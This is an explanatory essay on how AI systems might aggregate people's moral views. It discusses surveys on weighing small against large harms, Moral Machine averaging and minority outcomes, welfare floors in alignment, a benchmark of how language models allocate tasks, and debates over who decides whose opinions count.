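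Even moderate answers can lead to a contradiction. Suppose someone thinks that a gain of £100 for a poor person justifies taking £1 from each of any number of rich people, and that gains of £100 for each of ten rich people justify taking £1 from one poor person. If the second trade is made in each of 10,200 groups of one poor person and ten rich people, every rich person gains £100 and every poor person loses £1. Each following round takes £1 from every rich person to give £100 to one poor person, who shares it equally with the other poor people. After 101 rounds, every rich person is £1 worse off than at the start and every poor person is about a penny worse off. Someone who also accepts the transfer principle and replication invariance must approve every step.

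This contradiction requires a population of 112,200, and the contradictions that follow from other answers require a larger or smaller one. If we count everyone who may ever live, perhaps ten million times the present world population, the answers of all the respondents who rejected both extremes conflict with the two principles. Respondents who endorsed either principle were more likely to accept the first trade. In an earlier version of the study, *The tyranny puzzle in welfare economics*, Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) add that rejecting both extremes caused practical problems for moral reasoning in many cases.

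The study is better evidence about incomes than about harm. Some respondents wanted to know how the rich had earned their money, and others worried about incentives to work. One approved of the second trade because society would gain £99. None of these reasons would apply to a choice between a crushed hand and a missed football match.

### A life against minor ailments

Health services sometimes have to choose between saving a life and curing many minor ailments. In *Balancing small against large burdens*, Voorhoeve (2018) argues that common rules for allocating health care can favour curing the minor ailments, but that a sizeable share of the public would save the life however many ailments could be cured instead.

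Later evidence complicates this. *How do people balance death against lesser burdens?* reports the views of a representative sample of 389 people in the UK. Even when two groups were the same size, 44 per cent did not always give priority to the group facing the more severe harm. Most of the other 56 per cent rejected unlimited aggregation, the view that enough very small harms can outweigh a very large one.

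These figures support limited aggregation less than they seem to. "Most" of 56 per cent could be as little as 29 per cent of the whole sample. The answers of the 44 per cent are hard to reconcile with almost any rule, because anonymity and the Pareto principle together imply that preventing one person's death is better than preventing a lesser harm to somebody else. Some respondents may have cared about fair chances, which a list of final harms leaves out, and others may have misunderstood the questions. The researchers found no robust effect of the assumed status quo on the answers.

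In three experiments with 383 people in total, Kneer and Viehoff found that the intuitions behind limited aggregation were widespread. They also examined ties, a kind of case the philosopher Frances Kamm made well known. Suppose a doctor can save either one dying patient, or another dying patient and also cure a third person's sore throat. Many people think the sore throat should not decide who lives. Kneer and Viehoff found this judgement just as robust as the others, but it too conflicts with anonymity and the Pareto principle, unless giving both dying patients an equal chance is itself worth something.

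Even if a clear majority favoured limited aggregation, that would not show that it is right. Voorhoeve offers two explanations for the public's judgement, one of which would support it. The other, that people have a poor intuitive grasp of large numbers, would undermine it. If a billion headaches feel much the same as a million, people may refuse to let any number outweigh a death because they fail to imagine how much harm the larger numbers involve. Voorhoeve thinks better surveys could help decide between the explanations. For example, researchers could take people through Norcross's scale of injuries one step at a time and see which step they reject.

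### Averaging the voters

Some researchers have tried to build public opinion directly into machines. The best-known attempt began with the Moral Machine, a project in which millions of people around the world chose between two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, such as killing several young passengers or two elderly pedestrians. Awad and colleagues published the results in 2018, the same year that Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a way to turn the answers into a decision rule for driverless cars.

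Their method describes each outcome as a list of features and estimates how much weight each voter gives to every feature. It then averages the weights over all voters. In an emergency, the car would multiply each feature of an outcome by its average weight, add up the results and choose the outcome with the highest total.

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examine how this method treats a minority. Suppose 70 per cent of voters care only about how many people an outcome saves, and 30 per cent care only about how many of those people were obeying traffic rules. Averaging gives these two features weights of 0.7 and 0.3. When the groups disagree, the minority's preferred outcome wins only if its advantage in rule-followers saved is more than 7/3 times its disadvantage in total people saved. If every mixture of advantages and disadvantages is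 equally likely, this happens in 25.8 per cent of disputes, less than the minority's 30 per cent share of the vote.

The shortfall grows as the groups' values move further apart. Feffer and colleagues measure the distance by the angle between the two lists of weights, which is 0 degrees if the groups agree about everything and 180 degrees if they disagree about everything. For a 30 per cent minority, their model gives these results:

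| Angle between the groups | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 30° | 29.6% |
| 90° | 25.8% |
| 150° | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0% |

The minority does even worse if people misreport their preferences. In the example, the majority could pretend to dislike obedience to traffic rules and report weights of 0.90 and −0.43 instead of 1 and 0. The average weight on obedience is then 0.7 × −0.43 + 0.3 × 1, which is about zero, so the majority wins every dispute. The minority cannot improve its position by changing its own report. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find a report that gets it exactly what it wants. At any point where neither group can gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute. No such point exists if the groups are similar in size and almost completely opposed.

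They assume in their model that everyone within a group has the same values, but argue that the problems would remain if values varied within groups. Taking the median weight on each feature removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one voter at random and following that person's values also removes the incentive, and gives the minority its way 30 per cent of the time. The usual objection is that important decisions shouldn't depend on luck, but this objection is weaker if the car picks a new voter for each decision, because the luck evens out over thousands of decisions.

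### Choosing a model by its impact

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, put averaging and several of its rivals into one framework. Like Noothigattu and colleagues, they assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features. They then describe an AI model by its impact, which has one number for each feature:

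impact = average of (features of option 1 − features of option 2) × (chance of choosing option 1 − ½)

The average covers all the choices the model will face. A model that always tosses a coin has an impact of zero. To find how well a model serves someone, we multiply each number in its impact by the weight that person gives to the corresponding feature and add up the results.

The impact space is the set of all impacts that some model could have, including limiting cases. With a finite number of possible choices, it is a convex solid with flat faces. Maximising total welfare means finding the point of this solid that is farthest in one direction, a standard problem that computers solve easily. If the size of people's weights shows how much they care, the solution is the model that always follows the average weights. Noothigattu and colleagues' method therefore applies the sum rule to opinions,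 and the minority's small share of victories results from adding those opinions together.

#### Limits on harm

In this framework, designers can also guarantee that nobody's welfare falls below a chosen floor. Suppose a model makes two kinds of yes-or-no decision, and let x and y be the probabilities of a yes in each, minus ½. The impact space is a square in which x and y run from −½ to ½. Ann and Bob each have a welfare of 2x + y, while Carl has −3x + y. The total is x + 3y, which is highest when every decision is yes. Ann and Bob then get 1.5 each and Carl gets −1, which is worse than the 0 he would get if each decision were a coin toss.

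Requiring that no one's welfare fall below zero changes the best value of x to 1/6, so the model outputs yes for the first kind of decision two thirds of the time. Carl's welfare rises to 0, Ann's and Bob's fall to 0.83 each, and the total falls from 2 to 1.67. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a floor works like extra weight for the people it protects. Here, it has the same effect as counting Carl's welfare a third more heavily. With that weighting, changing x no longer affects the weighted total.

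Setting the floor at the highest level everyone can reach gives priority to the worst-off person, as minimax does. Designers can therefore choose a position between the sum rule and minimax by adjusting the floor. They can also set a floor for a group by adding up its members' weights, but gains to some members can then hide losses to others.

#### Four sets of opinions

Wojtowicz and colleagues tried the framework on survey data about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, Moral Machine dilemmas and responses from language models. In the kidney and food data, people mostly differed in how strongly they held their preferences. In the other two sets, they disagreed about which outcomes were better. In all four, following a randomly chosen voter lost only a limited part of the best possible total, although in theory the loss can be almost complete. For example, if nine people would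 each gain 1 from a decision and the tenth would lose 100, a randomly chosen voter would approve it nine times out of ten.

The language-model data came from 2,387 people. Some of them would have been better off with coin tosses than under the sum rule, the random-voter method, or reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard way to train a language model on people's choices between pairs of responses). Floors prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because a small number of people needed the protection.

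Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the standard training method, when it ignores who gave each answer, has the same effect as picking a random respondent for each question and copying their choice. In their model, this holds if the training questions resemble those in use. Developers who train this way have therefore adopted an aggregation rule, even if they never thought about social choice, and its weights depend on whom they recruited.

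However, "harm" has an unusual meaning here, since someone who answers questions about kidney allocation probably isn't waiting for a kidney. A floor stops the system from acting too often against that person's views, but it doesn't protect a patient who never took the survey. The strength of someone's preferences is also estimated from how consistently they chose, so a decisive respondent can count for more than a hesitant one with more at stake. The baseline is a coin toss, which would be a very poor way to match kidneys to patients.

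### Asking the language models

Language models learn from human writing and human feedback, so they may have already absorbed a sensible rule. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models divide work among 12 recipients. The models handed out questions one at a time, in 63 simulations of about 100 rounds each. Fairness was 1 minus the Gini index of the number of questions each recipient received. Efficiency was the number of correct answers relative to their cost. The final score was fairness multiplied by efficiency.

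| Who or what allocates the tasks | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | **36.5** |
| Rule: the best performers so far | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 (best model) | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High (worst model) | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency, but the figures suggest something less principled. Random choice scored higher than 15 of the 20 models, and both simple rules in the table scored higher than all 20. No model came close to the efficiency of the rule that favours the best performers, so the models' choices led to a lot of inequality without much output in return. This is partly because some highly rated models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their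 results.

"Utilitarian" is also the wrong word, because the benchmark measures recipients' welfare by the number of tasks they receive. Apart from repeated attempts at failed tasks, that total is the same however the model divides the tasks, so a utilitarian who cared about the recipients would have no reason to prefer one division over another. The recipients were small language models, which presumably gained nothing from the work. The test therefore shows how models from 2025 balanced output against equality in a game, not how they would weigh harm to people.

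The models' choices also depended on the wording of the instructions. When Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, fairness rose by 0.08 on average and efficiency fell by 6.3. When they limited DeepSeek-V3 to a single sentence of reasoning, its fairness fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Because a model's rule can change with the length of its answer, it is a poor candidate for the rule society should follow.

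### Somebody has to decide first

Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that designers cannot avoid ethical decisions by letting an AI follow public opinion, because they first have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The AI can't make these decisions by consulting the public, because it would first need to know whom to consult and how. Similarly, women in the United States and other countries first won the vote when men voted to give it to them.

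The seven-person example shows how much the result depends on whose views count. When all seven people vote, option A beats both of the others. If only persons 1 to 3 may vote, C wins, because it harms only the four people without a vote. Baum's real cases include children (about a quarter of the world's population is under 15), animals and future generations. A driverless car that learns from its passengers might drive fast and waste energy, harming everyone who has to live with the pollution.

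How people's views are measured matters as much. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, in which the annual discount rate ranged from −6 per cent, at which a future harm counts for more than a present one, to infinity, at which it counts for nothing. Some of this variation seems to come from how researchers measured people's preferences. A single person's behaviour and stated views can also conflict. If an environmentalist drives fast, a car with software that copied her driving would behave differently from one that followed her views on how people should drive.

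Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make a related argument that combining opinions only moves the moral choice somewhere less visible. In their example, a moderation system must decide whether to remove a famous photograph of a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in the Vietnam War. Privacy and dignity count against leaving it up, while its historical importance and public-domain status count in favour. If two favourable considerations are enough, the system should leave it up. If any consideration against an option vetoes it, neither option is acceptable, because removing the photograph would suppress a historical record.

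The company could ask its users instead, but it would still have to decide whether a majority is enough or whether a minority may veto the result. It would also have to decide whether the question should be put to a vote at all. Someone who objects to all nudity may want their own phone to block such pictures, and Baum and Slavkovik think outvoting them would violate their autonomy. They conclude only that designers should state their assumptions openly and let others challenge and revise them, not that designers should stop consulting people.

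### The democratic reply

Defenders of public consultation can accept all of this, because their main argument is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Seth Baum cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, for the view that an AI's programmers have no special claim to a bigger vote than everybody else. Defenders need to show only that deciding together is fairer than letting a few engineers decide for everyone, not that the public is right about ethics or that the procedure is neutral.

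Seth Baum grants that consulting people may reduce how far designers impose their own views, but he thinks this is only a weak reason for it. That seems too dismissive. Designers who let all adults vote on a car's speed have made a moral choice, but they leave far more for others to decide than designers who set the speed themselves. People can also challenge the rules about who votes, as women's suffrage shows, although those who already have the vote must agree to the change.

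Another defence of asking people is that crowds make better decisions than individuals. As Seth Baum points out, this needs an independent standard of what counts as better, and public opinion can't supply one without circular reasoning. The argument from fairness avoids this problem, but it supports following the result, not believing that it is correct. Someone who loses a vote on how to weigh headaches against deaths may have reason to obey the result but no reason to change their mind.

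Fairness also requires more than counting votes, since a majority can vote to place a grave harm on a few people. Feffer and colleagues recommend discussion between the groups as well as better voting rules, so that a minority can explain what it stands to lose. Designers could also limit how badly anyone can be harmed, or give a minority extra votes. The United States Senate has a similar rule, giving every state two senators regardless of population, which protects small states but gives their residents more influence per person. People could vote on how much protection a minority should get, but someone would first have to decide whether the minority's votes should count for more in that ballot.
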